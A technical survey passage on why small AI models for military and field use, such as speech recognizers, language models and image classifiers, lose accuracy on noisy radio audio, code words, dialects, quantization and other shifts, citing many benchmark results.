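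Dargis, Znotins and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with operational radio traffic in Latvian. They tested Latvian-adapted versions of two multilingual recognizers, Whisper and MMS. Both did substantially worse on the radio traffic than on ordinary Latvian benchmarks. The researchers attribute most of the errors to training data that contained little narrow-band sound and few specialist terms or sentence fragments, rather than to poor sound alone. The two causes overlap, however, because static, like fog in an image, can both be unfamiliar to a model and hide information.

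The effect of accent is also hard to isolate, because Singapore's recordings differ from the European ones in place names, phrases and equipment as well as in how people speak. Wee and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which accuracy on air traffic speech differed by up to 26 percent between accents. They also describe an Airbus model that made more errors on familiar accents after fine-tuning on Chinese-accented speech. An accent changes only how words sound, but dialects and code words can also change which words people use.

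Developers who can't get enough real radio traffic may be able to train on simulated traffic. Wüstenbecker and colleagues collected more than 2,000 hours of YouTube videos in which hobbyists play air traffic controllers in online simulators. Three recognizers transcribed the speech, and a language model merged their transcripts and discarded irrelevant chatter. The researchers then trained a recognizer with only 115 million parameters on 464 hours of the resulting data. Its WER on real ATCO2 traffic was 21.1 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for an older, larger model trained on two smaller collections with human transcripts.

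The new model had no real radio traffic in its training data, so the result is encouraging for small devices. It might not help Singapore much, because about 92 percent of the videos feature European or North American accents.

### When cleaner audio produces worse transcripts

Filtering out noise before recognition makes a recording sound cleaner but can also remove speech. One common filter, spectral gating, divides the sound into frequency bands, estimates the noise level in each and turns down anything below that level. If the noise level in one band is 10, a vowel with a strength of 40 passes through, but a soft "f" with a strength of 8 almost disappears along with the noise. Wee and colleagues ran this filter on their recordings, which may have contributed to the untuned models' poor scores. Their fine-tuned models, by contrast, had learned from recordings filtered the same way.

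Dargis and colleagues found that cleaning up Latvian radio audio could make it sound better but did little to help the recognizers and often made them less accurate. In *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues (2026) measured this harm on police body camera audio by testing several ways of preparing it for Whisper Large v3.

| Preparation | WER (%) |
|---|---|
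| Adjusting the volume only | 29.8 |
| DeepFilterNet, a neural noise filter | 37.0 |
| SpeechBrain's speech enhancement | 45.0 |

The likely reason is that Whisper's 680,000 hours of training recordings include plenty of ordinary noise but little speech with the artificial gaps and smoothing that a filter leaves. A filter can therefore replace noise that is common in the training data with distortion that is rare there. Vishnoi and colleagues used DeepFilterNet only to work out who was speaking, and gave Whisper the unfiltered sound at an even volume.

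The complete system had a word error rate of 32.4 percent, slightly worse than the 29.7 percent of a simpler system that used raw audio. These scores are rough. Only four of the eight test recordings came from body cameras, and the others include parliamentary debates and a television interview. The 32.4 percent is also based on just 484 spoken words, which can't be everything said in 31 minutes of recordings, since people usually say more than 100 words a minute. The difference between the two systems amounts to about 13 words and could easily be chance.

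Filtering out noise can also change what a message appears to mean. *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* (2026) gave transcripts of spoken commands to a language model and checked whether it identified the speaker's intention. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 15.4 percent of the time with noisy speech and 29.4 percent of the time after a filter called MetricGAN+ was applied, although the second figure covers only some of the recordings. Military orders are often short and formulaic, and in this study commands of that kind were affected more than open-ended requests, because they contain fewer other words from which to recover the meaning.

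Filtering does help some recognizers. In *A Study of Enhancement, Augmentation, and Autoencoder Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2018), a recognizer trained only on close microphones had a WER of 70.3 percent on speech from a distant microphone. A filter trained on paired recordings to make distant speech resemble close speech reduced this to 54.2 percent, so its output was closer to the recognizer's training data. A filter that removed only echoes reduced the WER only to 70.0 percent. Similarly, dehazing mainly helped drone detectors that had not been trained on fog.

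The most consistent improvement in the Latvian study came from voice activity detection, which finds the parts of a recording that contain speech and sends only those to the recognizer. Whisper then receives less static, in which it can produce words that nobody said. But a detector can also cut out real speech, and the one used with Whisper in the body-camera study missed 23 percent of it. Vishnoi and colleagues also turned off a Whisper setting that uses the previous transcript as context, because mistakes in one noisy passage sometimes spread to the next.

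### Gaps in the connection

Digital links often send speech in packets that each hold about 20 milliseconds of sound. Losing ten packets in a row removes a fifth of a second, which is longer than the average word at the speed controllers speak. Unlike static, packet loss can leave the surrounding words clear. A recognizer may fill the gap with a likely word, but in "turn ... at the bridge" it couldn't determine from the sound or the grammar whether the missing word was "left" or "right".

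*Research on the impact of network degradation on automatic speech recognition models* (Polevoi and Loukachevitch, 2026) introduces a Russian-language benchmark that simulates the effects of an unstable internet connection on speech. It measures the damage automatically, so researchers can compare the robustness of different recognizers. Some digital military radios also lose packets, but the benchmark doesn't simulate a radio channel, so the most robust recognizer on it may not be the best one for a field radio.

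### From wrong words to wrong orders

A WER of 10 percent sounds low, but one wrong word can spoil an order. If each word has the same chance p of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that all n words are right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a six-word order such as "move two tanks to the bridge", a WER of 10 percent gives 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. (This treats WER as the chance of an error at each word and ignores the complication of added words.)

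| WER | Six-word order intact | Twelve-word order intact |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% |
| 20% | 26% | 7% |
| 30% | 12% | 1% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

By this estimate, Singapore's fine-tuned Small model would transcribe about 54 percent of six-word orders perfectly on local recordings. On ATCOSIM, where its WER is 51.1 percent, it would transcribe about 1 percent perfectly, though many of the counted errors may be only differences in how the text is written.

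Real errors tend to cluster in the messages with the most static or the least familiar speakers, so more of the other messages are intact than if errors occurred independently. Suppose four messages in five are perfect and half the words in the fifth are wrong. The word error rate is 10 percent, but about 80 percent of six-word orders contain no errors.

A reader can often correct a misheard ordinary word, but a wrong digit in a map reference is harder to notice because the result looks just as plausible. If each digit independently has a 10 percent chance of error, an eight-digit reference is entirely correct only 43 percent of the time.

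Radio procedure offers some protection, because the receiver of an order often reads it back. Software could transcribe both the order and the readback, and accept the order only if the transcripts match. If each transcript has a 53 percent chance of being perfect and their errors are independent, both will be perfect 28 percent of the time, and at least one will be perfect 78 percent of the time. When the transcripts differ, the software can't determine which is right, so a person would have to listen to most of the orders. Both transcripts could also contain the same mistake, especially in a call sign or place name that was missing from the recognizer's training data.

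## Code words, jargon and rare dialects

A listener can have a perfect transcript of a message and still not understand it. In early 2024, a Ukrainian radio operator with the call sign Mikhass heard a Russian order to "brew five Chinese tea bags on 38 orange". He knew it meant preparing five Chinese-made artillery shells and firing them at a particular Ukrainian position in the Serebryansky Forest, according to *Detecting Russian ‘carrots’ and ‘tea bags’*, an Associated Press story published by The Star. He warned the commander there, who had a few minutes to get his men into their trenches.

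Code words are harder for a language model than jargon or dialects because the people using a code can change it whenever they like. Jargon and dialects change slowly, so a model can learn unfamiliar ones from enough examples.

### Tea bags, carrots and cucumbers

The Russian troops also called mortars "cucumbers" and grenade launchers "carrots", and gave locations as a number and a colour. Even if a recognizer transcribed these words with a WER of zero, a language model could still interpret the message as being about food, so a better recognizer doesn't help with this kind of concept shift.

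A capable model might flag the order as odd, since tea is not brewed on a colour, and guess from the word order that "38 orange" is a place. But the sentence does not show that "tea bags" are shells rather than mines, or where 38 orange is. The Ukrainian unit, about 50 people, worked this out by comparing hours of daily radio traffic with drone images, maps and the places where shells landed. This took months, even with some help from specialized software.

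Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that "carrots" means grenade launchers. If it does, grenades follow 60 percent of the messages that mention carrots, and if it doesn't, they follow 20 percent by coincidence. Each message that grenades follow multiplies the odds by 60/20, or 3, so three in a row raise them to 27 to 1. But the Russians know that Ukrainians are listening, and routinely send false messages. If half of the messages are false, grenades follow only 40 percent of all messages that mention carrots, even when the guess is right. Each success then multiplies the odds by only 2, and the analyst needs five in a row to get past 27 to 1.

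A fixed vocabulary fails once the code changes. If decoding takes three months, the finished dictionary is useful for nine months when a code lasts a year, but is always out of date when the code changes every three months. An old dictionary can also be worse than none, because the Russians could reuse "carrots" to mean mortars. Locations are especially slow to learn. The unit had decoded hundreds of them, and if the numbers follow no pattern, knowing where 38 orange is doesn't help locate 39 orange.

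Engineers could store the code words in a table that the software adds to each prompt, rather than in the model's parameters. An analyst could then correct an entry in a minute without retraining the model. This would save engineering time, but working out what the code words mean would still take months. Nobody seems to have published a test of a language model on intercepted code talk.

### Military jargon

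Manuals define most military jargon, so developers can collect it and train models on it. In October 2022, US Army analysts were using T0, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to summarize documents from a large experiment. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) reports the analysts' impression, not a measured result, that T0 often did well but faltered on text full of Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment. The Army team then fine-tuned models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications.

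Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, measured how much such training can improve a model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open Chinese model, on US military publications and then on 255,000 questions and answers drawn from those publications and defence news. The test has 973 four-option multiple-choice questions and 2,638 open questions, with answers to the open questions graded from 0 to 100 by another language model.

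| Model | Parameters (billions) | Multiple choice (%) | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 70.2 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 77.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3 with military training | 8 | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3 | 30 | 78.1 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | unpublished | 92.2 | 72.3 |

Training on military material added 8.7 points to the multiple-choice score, while switching to the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 added only 0.8. Qwen3 uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The trained model's average on general benchmarks didn't fall.

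The gain might be smaller elsewhere, because the same software wrote the training and test questions from the same kinds of documents. GPT-5 also chose which questions to keep, which may have favoured it. The sources are public, mostly American documents in English that cover concepts, roles and procedures. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model can read a terse message in which "CP" could mean a command post or a checkpoint, and it shows even less about Russian or Ukrainian military slang.

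*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company EdgeRunner AI, makes the stronger claim that the company's fine-tuned 20-billion-parameter model matches GPT-5 on military questions. The test questions are secret, and the company published only relative error rates. On 5,000 general military questions, with both models at their medium reasoning setting, its model made 5.4 percent fewer errors than GPT-5. That could mean it got 9.5 percent of the questions wrong and GPT-5 got 10 percent wrong, or 37.8 percent and 40 percent.

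The company also counted any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. At the same setting, its model made 32 percent more errors than GPT-5 on combat medicine and 39 percent more on cyber operations, and both count as ties. The cyber test has only 142 questions, so it could fail to detect even a large real difference.

### How a model splits words into tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list, which developers build before they train the model. The most common way to build the list starts with single letters or bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text, and joins that pair into a new token. It repeats this many thousands of times. If "tank" is common in the collection, this process joins "t" and "a" into "ta", then adds "n" and finally "k".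 Words that are rare in the collection never get their own token.

In Hutsul, a Ukrainian dialect from the Carpathian Mountains, the word for apple is "yebluko" instead of the standard "yabluko". A tokenizer might have a single token for the standard word but split the Hutsul one into "ye", "blu" and "ko". During training, the model has many chances to connect the "yabluko" token with fruit. But the three pieces also occur in many unrelated words, so the model can learn the Hutsul word only from their combination, which is rare in the training text.

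Text in some scripts breaks up even further. Computers usually store an English letter as one byte, but a letter in the Ethiopic script, used for Amharic and Tigrinya, as three. A tokenizer that learned few combinations of Ethiopic bytes may split a single letter into several tokens.

*The African Language Tax* (2026) counted tokens per word in 22 languages with 11 tokenizers. With one of OpenAI's tokenizers, English averages 1.22 tokens per word and the median African language 2.29. Amharic and Tigrinya words take 6 to 10 tokens with most tokenizers, and words in N'Ko, a West African script, take 8.7 to 10.9 with all of them. At 8 tokens per word, a 30-word Amharic message takes 240 tokens, while an English message of the same length takes about 37. A field device generating 10 tokens per second would take 24 seconds to write the Amharic message and under 4 to write the English one.

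Accuracy also tends to be lower when words split into more tokens. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared 10 models on 16 African languages. Each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of up to 18.5 percentage points, but the link was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons. It doesn't prove that the splitting caused the errors, because languages whose words split into many tokens also tend to have little training text. Many have complex grammar too, so each word has many forms and each form is rare.

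Small models probably suffer more from the shortage of text. Training reduces the average error over all the training text, and a dialect that makes up one part in 10,000 barely affects that average. A small model has few parameters to share among its languages, and training uses most of them for the common ones. Norwegian has millions of speakers, but until recently only the extremely large commercial models could write it passably, according to *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025).

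### Arabic dialects

Most written Arabic is in the standard language, but people speak in regional dialects. For *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), Altakrori, Habash and colleagues had translators put 3,135 exam-style questions into standard Arabic and the Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan dialects. Because the questions are the same in each version, differences in score come from the language. Across 19 open models with 1.6 to 13 billion parameters, average accuracy was 62.8 percent in English, 51.9 percent in standard Arabic and 47.7 percent in the dialects.

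The table compares models of different sizes from the same family. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the last column subtracts 25 from each score before calculating the share lost.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Standard Arabic | Dialects | Points lost | Share lost above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | 2.7 | 43.4 | 38.4 | 5.0 | 27% |
| Jais | 6.8 | 48.2 | 42.9 | 5.3 | 23% |
| Jais | 13.0 | 52.0 | 47.0 | 5.0 | 19% |
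| Gemma 3 | 4.3 | 44.1 | 39.8 | 4.3 | 23% |
| Gemma 3 | 12.2 | 62.6 | 58.7 | 3.9 | 10% |
| Falcon-H1 | 3.1 | 48.4 | 44.3 | 4.1 | 18% |
| Falcon-H1 | 7.6 | 62.4 | 57.2 | 5.2 | 14% |
| Nile-Chat | 3.9 | 49.5 | 46.2 | 3.3 | 13% |
| Nile-Chat | 11.8 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 3.9 | 10% |
| Jais 2 | 8.1 | 59.0 | 55.3 | 3.7 | 11% |
| Jais 2 | 72.4 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 3.5 | 8% |

Larger and smaller models lost similar numbers of points, but in every family the smaller model lost a larger share of its above-chance score. Scores were lowest in Moroccan Arabic, which shares the fewest words with standard Arabic. Shared vocabulary can't fully explain the scores, though, because Saudi Arabic shares the most and models didn't score highest on it.

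Some of the models could answer questions in English that they got wrong in Arabic. Qwen3-4B scored 27.6 percent on the dialect questions, barely above guessing, and 55.0 percent after Google Translate converted the same questions to English. Translation raised scores by an average of 5.6 points across all 19 models, or about 3.6 points without Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. Google Translate needs an internet connection, so a disconnected device would have to carry its own translation model. Naming the dialect in the prompt without translating the question lowered scores by about 2 points on average.

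*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could choose the culturally appropriate reply from three options in everyday conversations from 13 countries. When the conversations were in dialect rather than standard Arabic, accuracy fell from 78.3 to 71.6 percent for SILMA-9B, from 67.1 to 60.9 for Gemma 2 9B and from 45.6 to 41.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. The large commercial models had essentially no dialect gap on this test, with GPT-5 going from 94.3 to 94.8 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 94.2 to 93.9. An OpenAI model drafted the conversations before native speakers rewrote them, which might have helped GPT-5 a little but wouldn't explain Gemini's score.

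### Written Ukrainian dialects

A system that processes intercepted messages may first have to identify their language. For *A Dialectal Corpus for Ukrainian*, Frund and Ahmadi collected dialect texts from 18 regions, including Donetsk, Luhansk and Sumy, and ran them through fastText, a language identifier light enough to run on an ordinary processor. FastText often mislabeled the texts as Russian, Belarusian, Bulgarian or other languages.

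The F-score combines the share of Ukrainian texts that fastText found with the share of its "Ukrainian" labels that were right, and a perfect score is 1. FastText averaged 0.75, and its lowest score was 0.56 for Sumy, which borders Russia. Since all of these texts are Ukrainian, no "Ukrainian" label could be wrong, so a score of 0.56 would mean that fastText recognized only about 39 percent of the Sumy lines. Software that sorts messages by language would send the rest to the wrong model.

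Training a new identifier on dialect examples raised the score to 0.99. Part of that gain may come from recognizing the style of transcribed speech rather than the dialect itself, because the dialect texts are transcripts and the texts in other languages came from a separate general collection. A fairer test would also use transcribed speech in Russian and Belarusian.

Frund and Ahmadi also asked several models to rewrite dialect sentences in standard Ukrainian. On COMET, an automatic measure of how well a translation keeps the meaning, GPT-3.5 scored 0.80, EuroLLM-9B 0.76, Llama 3.1 8B 0.73 and Mistral 7B 0.66. EuroLLM sometimes repeated itself endlessly, and Llama occasionally refused to translate because it treated the dialect as incomplete or misleading text. The three smaller models were quantized, with no full-precision versions for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes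 from quantization. Many of the texts are descriptions of how people cook borshch, so they contain little military vocabulary.

A small fine-tuned model can outperform a much larger one on a narrow task. In *Vuyko Mistral*, Kyslyi, Maksymiuk and Pysmennyi (2025) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to translate standard Ukrainian into the Hutsul dialect, using 9,852 real sentence pairs and about 52,000 artificial ones. Their best model scored 74.4 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences match a reference translation. GPT-4o scored 56.6, even with grammar rules and example sentences in its prompt. They left the small models without fine-tuning out of the comparison because these models did much worse.

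However, the test sentences came from the same novel as much of the training data, and no human rated the results. The task was also to translate into Hutsul, while someone trying to understand a Hutsul speaker needs translation out of it. Kyslyi and his co-authors warn that their data lack vocabulary for subjects like aviation, technology and politics.

### Hutsul and Amharic speech

*Building ASR Resources for the Hutsul Dialect of Ukrainian* (Kyslyi, Orlovskyi and colleagues, 2026) tested speech recognizers on 19 hours of one native speaker reading that novel aloud. The table gives WER in percent before and after fine-tuning on 80 percent of the clips.

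| Recognizer | Parameters (millions) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniASR | 300 | 76.8 | 13.8 |
| OmniASR | 1,000 | 80.1 | 13.1 |
| Wav2Vec2-XLSR | 300 | – | 13.6 |
| Whisper Small | 244 | – | 17.8 |
| Whisper Medium | 769 | – | 14.6 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 1,550 | 60.8 | 13.2–14.3 |

(The paper gives two slightly different results for the fine-tuned Large v3.)

After fine-tuning, the 300-million-parameter models did almost as well as models three to five times their size. Most of the remaining errors involved dialect word endings and spelling. Fine-tuning also raised the share of clips that Whisper Large v3 transcribed perfectly from 0.2 to 25.8 percent. If errors were independent, only about 5 percent of 19-word clips would have had none, but real errors cluster and the clips vary in length.

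These scores all come from one familiar voice reading one book. KSE-RESEARCH-Group's *whisper-small*, a Whisper Small model fine-tuned on a larger Ukrainian dialect collection, had a WER of 30.4 percent on that collection's test clips, according to its model page. The page gives no score from before fine-tuning, and neither collection contains radio noise.

Fine-tuning on rare speech can also fail completely. In *Whispering in Amharic*, Gete, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper Small on three sets of Amharic recordings. FLEURS, with 3,609 training clips, was already part of Whisper's original training data. Common Voice supplied 698 clips, and BDU, a noisy collection from Bahir Dar University, supplied 10,875. The table gives WER in percent.

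| Fine-tuned on | FLEURS test | BDU test (noisy) | Common Voice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS | 39.1 | 77.9 | 72.0 |
| Common Voice | 103.2 | 100.0 | 113 |
| BDU | 99.6 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| FLEURS, then Common Voice | 48.0 | 80.5 | 62.7 |
| FLEURS and Common Voice together | 31.7 | 75.8 | 59.4 |
| All three together | 33.4 | 108.8 | 60.2 |

The models trained only on new data got almost nothing right. Gete and colleagues conclude that a model needs familiar data alongside the new material. The clearest support is that training on FLEURS and then on Common Voice raised the FLEURS error from 39.1 to 48.0 percent, while mixing the two lowered it to 31.7 percent. The model trained in sequence had lost some of what it had learned.

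The BDU result probably has another cause. A model with more than 10,000 training clips should have an error rate below 96.8 percent on test clips from the same collection. Adding BDU to the other two sets also raised the BDU error rate from 75.8 to 108.8 percent. Mismatched transcripts or poor training settings could explain both results, but it isn't clear from the paper which one did. A team in the field should therefore test a newly tuned recognizer on its own recordings before replacing the old one.

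The best model had a word error rate of 75.8 percent on noisy speech, but it got only about 20 percent of the characters wrong, so many of the wrong words were close to the right ones. A human reader could often correct them, but a program searching for an exact place name would miss a misspelled one.

### Quantization and rare languages

Fitting a language model onto a field device usually requires quantization, and several studies have found that this reduces performance more in rare languages than in English. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) tested five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 55 language pairs. The larger models mostly kept their quality even with few bits per parameter. Models under 10 billion parameters clearly got worse, especially in languages with little training text, and quantization sometimes left a model unable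 to translate such a language into English at all.

*Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) found that in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, cutting each parameter to 3 bits raised perplexity two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that always gives the right token a 1-in-20 chance has a perplexity of 20.

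Not all studies agree. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* found that K-quantization, the family of formats that Frund and Ahmadi used for their small models, did not harm performance in other languages more than in English. The effect may depend on the quantization method, the number of bits and the size of the model.

One possible cause is the sample text that many quantization methods use to decide which rounding errors matter most. An English sample protects the parameters most important for English. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) compared samples in different languages on Llama 3.1 8B, and a multilingual sample gave the lowest average perplexity across 10 languages.

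Thomas instead repaired models after quantization by training a small correction for each language, similar to the LoRA corrections that Stein and colleagues used for camouflage. Each correction adds 0.12 percent to the model's parameters, or about 7 megabytes for a 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, so a device could carry dozens. For languages in non-Latin scripts, the corrections reversed 70 to 83 percent of the damage as measured by perplexity. They recovered only 17 to 28 percent of the accuracy lost on exam questions, so perplexity alone would greatly overstate the repair. The device would also have to identify the language first, and the fastText results suggest that it could choose the Russian correction for a speaker from Sumy.

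## Whether small size itself makes models brittle

In many of the experiments described so far, small models lost more accuracy than large ones, but not in all of them. The smallest YOLOv8 detector lost the most to thermal crossover, yet size made almost no difference among the newer YOLO11 detectors. Small Arabic language models lost a larger share of their above-chance score on dialects than large ones did. A fine-tuned Whisper Small matched a model three times its size on familiar radio speech but did worse on other recordings.

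These comparisons rarely show why a small model did worse, because a model that fits on a drone usually differs from a data-centre model in several ways. It has fewer parameters, and its developers may have used less varied data for pretraining, the first round of training on a large general collection. Engineers may then have quantized or pruned it, fine-tuned it on a narrow set of examples, and shrunk the images it receives. Each of these differences could make a model brittle, and each would need a different remedy.

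### Isolating five possible causes

To test one cause, researchers have to change it and hold the other four constant.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Fewer parameters | several sizes of one design, with the same training data and method |
| Narrower pretraining data | one design at one size, pretrained on a narrow and a broad collection |
| Compression | one trained model before and after quantization or pruning |
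| Narrow fine-tuning | one model before and after fine-tuning |
| Lower input resolution | one model given the same pictures at two resolutions |

Few published comparisons vary model size alone. In van Woerden and colleagues' tests on covered military vehicles, for example, resolution changed along with size.

Each comparison also needs a score on familiar data. A model that makes more mistakes in good weather will probably make more in snow too, and that alone doesn't mean snow affects it unusually badly.

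### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested them on familiar and shifted images. They then plotted each model's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on familiar ones. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, so a model's accuracy on familiar images predicted its accuracy on shifted images, even though the latter was often much lower.

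One of the tests used satellite images. The training images dated from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted ones from 2016 to 2018. The shifted score was a model's accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst. Across 162 models, the line explained 98.4 percent of the variation in the shifted scores.

The line is straight only when each accuracy is converted to a number of standard deviations, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84.1 percent becomes 1 and 97.7 percent becomes 2. Suppose snow multiplies every model's converted value by 0.7. A large model that scores 97.7 percent on familiar images drops from 2 to 1.4, which is 91.9 percent. A small model that scores 84.1 percent drops from 1 to 0.7, which is 75.8 percent. The small model loses 8.3 points and the large one loses 5.8, even though both are on the same line.

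Suppose a second small model also scores 84.1 percent on familiar images, but only 65 percent in snow. That is about 11 points below the line, so this model, unlike the first, is more brittle than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

The two models need different remedies. Almost anything that raises the first model's ordinary accuracy should also help it in snow. The second model has some additional problem, such as a shortcut or damage from compression, which the engineer has to find. A soldier who needs the right answer today is still better off with the large model than with either of these.

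Miller and colleagues also varied model size, training length and the number of training images. Each change moved models to a different point on the same line. These experiments used small everyday pictures, but the researchers found the same result with satellite images and artificial fog.

They offer a simple theory of why a line appears. Imagine each class as a round cloud of points, and a classifier as a flat boundary between two clouds. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their width by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. If the data have many dimensions, then

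Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to standard deviations. In the snow example, α/γ is 0.7. The ratio depends only on the shift, so it is the same for every classifier, large or small.

The theory assumes that the push does not depend on the classifier. If an opponent knows the classifier and chooses the direction that hurts it most, models with equal ordinary accuracy can score very differently. Snow meets this assumption better than a camouflage pattern designed to defeat a particular detector.

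The line also failed in some tests without an opponent. The researchers trained models to find tumours in tissue slides, then tested them on slides from another hospital. Models with 95 percent accuracy on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on the new ones. When the researchers added random noise to everyday pictures, the line explained only 44 percent of the variation in accuracy.

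### Larger image models

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 image classifiers on AI-generated pictures of 100 kinds of animals and objects, including jeeps, cannons and warplanes. The researchers gradually added 14 changes to the pictures. Six were snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorms, and the other eight were visual styles such as cartoons and pencil sketches. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of the models, averaged over all 14 changes.

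| Model | Parameters (millions) | No change | Strongest change | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 90 | 72 | 19 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 91 | 72 | 18 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 89 | 73 | 16 |
| DeiT3 Small | 22 | 92 | 77 | 15 |
| DeiT3 Base | 87 | 91 | 79 | 12 |
| DeiT3 Huge | 632 | 92 | 81 | 11 |
| DINOv2 Small | 22 | 92 | 81 | 11 |
| DINOv2 Large | 304 | 92 | 86 | 6 |
| DINOv2 Giant | 1,137 | 91 | 84 | 7 |

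(The losses come from unrounded scores, so some differ by a point from the other columns.)

In all three families, the smallest model lost the most. Dünkel and colleagues then calculated the partial correlation between size and shifted accuracy, which measures how closely the two go together after accounting for ordinary accuracy. For the DeiT3 family it was −0.358, so larger models did slightly worse than expected from their ordinary accuracy. The researchers conclude that the larger models' advantage comes from their higher ordinary accuracy, not their extra parameters.

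That conclusion is not very secure, because the DeiT3 family has only five sizes and ordinary accuracy usually rises with size, which makes the two hard to separate. Results from the benchmark's own pictures also count against it. DeiT3 Small and Huge both scored 92 percent on the unchanged pictures, but Huge was 4 points ahead under the strongest changes. DINOv2 Small and Large also scored the same on the unchanged pictures, and Large was 5 points ahead under the strongest changes. The unchanged pictures may have been too easy to show how much better the larger models were. A harder ordinary test might have shown robustness rising in step with ordinary accuracy.

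Training made a bigger difference than size. Dünkel and colleagues also report a relative score, which divides the extra errors that the changes cause in a model by the extra errors they cause in AlexNet, a network from 2012. A lower score is better. The score improved from 0.75 for DeiT3 Small to 0.58 for DeiT3 Huge, which has 29 times as many parameters. DeiT3 Base scored 0.61, while an older model with much the same design and size, trained on the same images with a less modern recipe, scored 0.93.

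In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 from scratch, so pretraining could not affect the comparison. The larger networks did no better on tests whose images differed from the training data. One of these tests was Waterbirds, in which most training pictures show water birds over water and land birds over land. Adding parameters did not stop the networks from using the background as a shortcut. A standard network got 88.8 percent right on familiar data but only 32.2 percent on the worst combination of bird and background.

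A different training method did help. Li and colleagues' model learned what pictures with each label look like, rather than learning to choose a label directly. It then chose the label that made a new picture most likely, and scored 79.4 percent in the worst combination. That model was much larger than the ResNets, but the method also helped on a text task with models of equal size, raising the worst-group score from 35.7 to 61.4 percent. It lowered ordinary accuracy on that task from 91.4 to 79.8 percent. For images, it also needs far too much computation for a drone.

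The three ResNets range only from 26 to 60 million parameters, so this experiment can't rule out a difference between a 3-million-parameter detector and one with a billion.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and resolution

Dünkel and colleagues tested two models that share the ViT-Base design and differ only, or nearly only, in their pretraining. The one trained only on the standard ImageNet collection, with 1,000 classes, had a relative score of 0.93. The one first trained on a larger version, with about 21,000 classes, scored 0.72. This is good evidence that narrow pretraining makes an image classifier more brittle.

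Pretraining without labels can help as much as adding more labelled pictures. Other ViT-Base models first learned from the standard collection without using its labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of each picture. They scored between about 0.64 and 0.73, as good as or better than the model trained on the larger labelled collection. A team without millions of labelled pictures could therefore improve its pretraining this way.

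The benefit of broad pretraining may depend on the camera's position. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned did better on both familiar and shifted data than networks trained from scratch. On satellite images, both groups followed the same line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data, but on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, the pretrained networks followed a different line. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's many viewpoints help a network handle new ground-level cameras but don't help much when every picture is taken from overhead. If they are right, pretraining on web photographs may help a ground vehicle's model in new places more than it helps a reconnaissance drone's.

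CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written names, shows how narrow fine-tuning can affect brittleness. One version had a relative score of 0.23 without any fine-tuning on ImageNet. A fine-tuned model of the same design and size scored 0.48, which means the benchmark's changes to the images hurt it about twice as much. The fine-tuned model was more brittle, but it still made a third fewer errors across the benchmark because it started from a much higher accuracy. In the thermal experiment by Medeiros and colleagues, however, fine-tuning left a detector completely unable to find pedestrians at low contrast.

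Resolution made little difference between two large CLIP models of the same design. The one that received pictures 224 pixels wide fell from 87 to 82 percent, and the one that received them 336 pixels wide fell from 88 to 83. But the objects in these pictures are usually large, whereas shrinking a drone's video can leave a distant tank only a few pixels wide. Low resolution is therefore a well-supported cause of failure for small, distant targets, but not for close-ups.

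### When 4-bit quantization hides a loss

Compression is the easiest of the five causes to isolate, because engineers can test the same model before and after compressing it. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, July 2026) did this with several image classifiers, storing most of their parameters in 4 bits. Three of them were transformers from the DeiT family, the predecessor of DeiT3, and all three lost less than 1 point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

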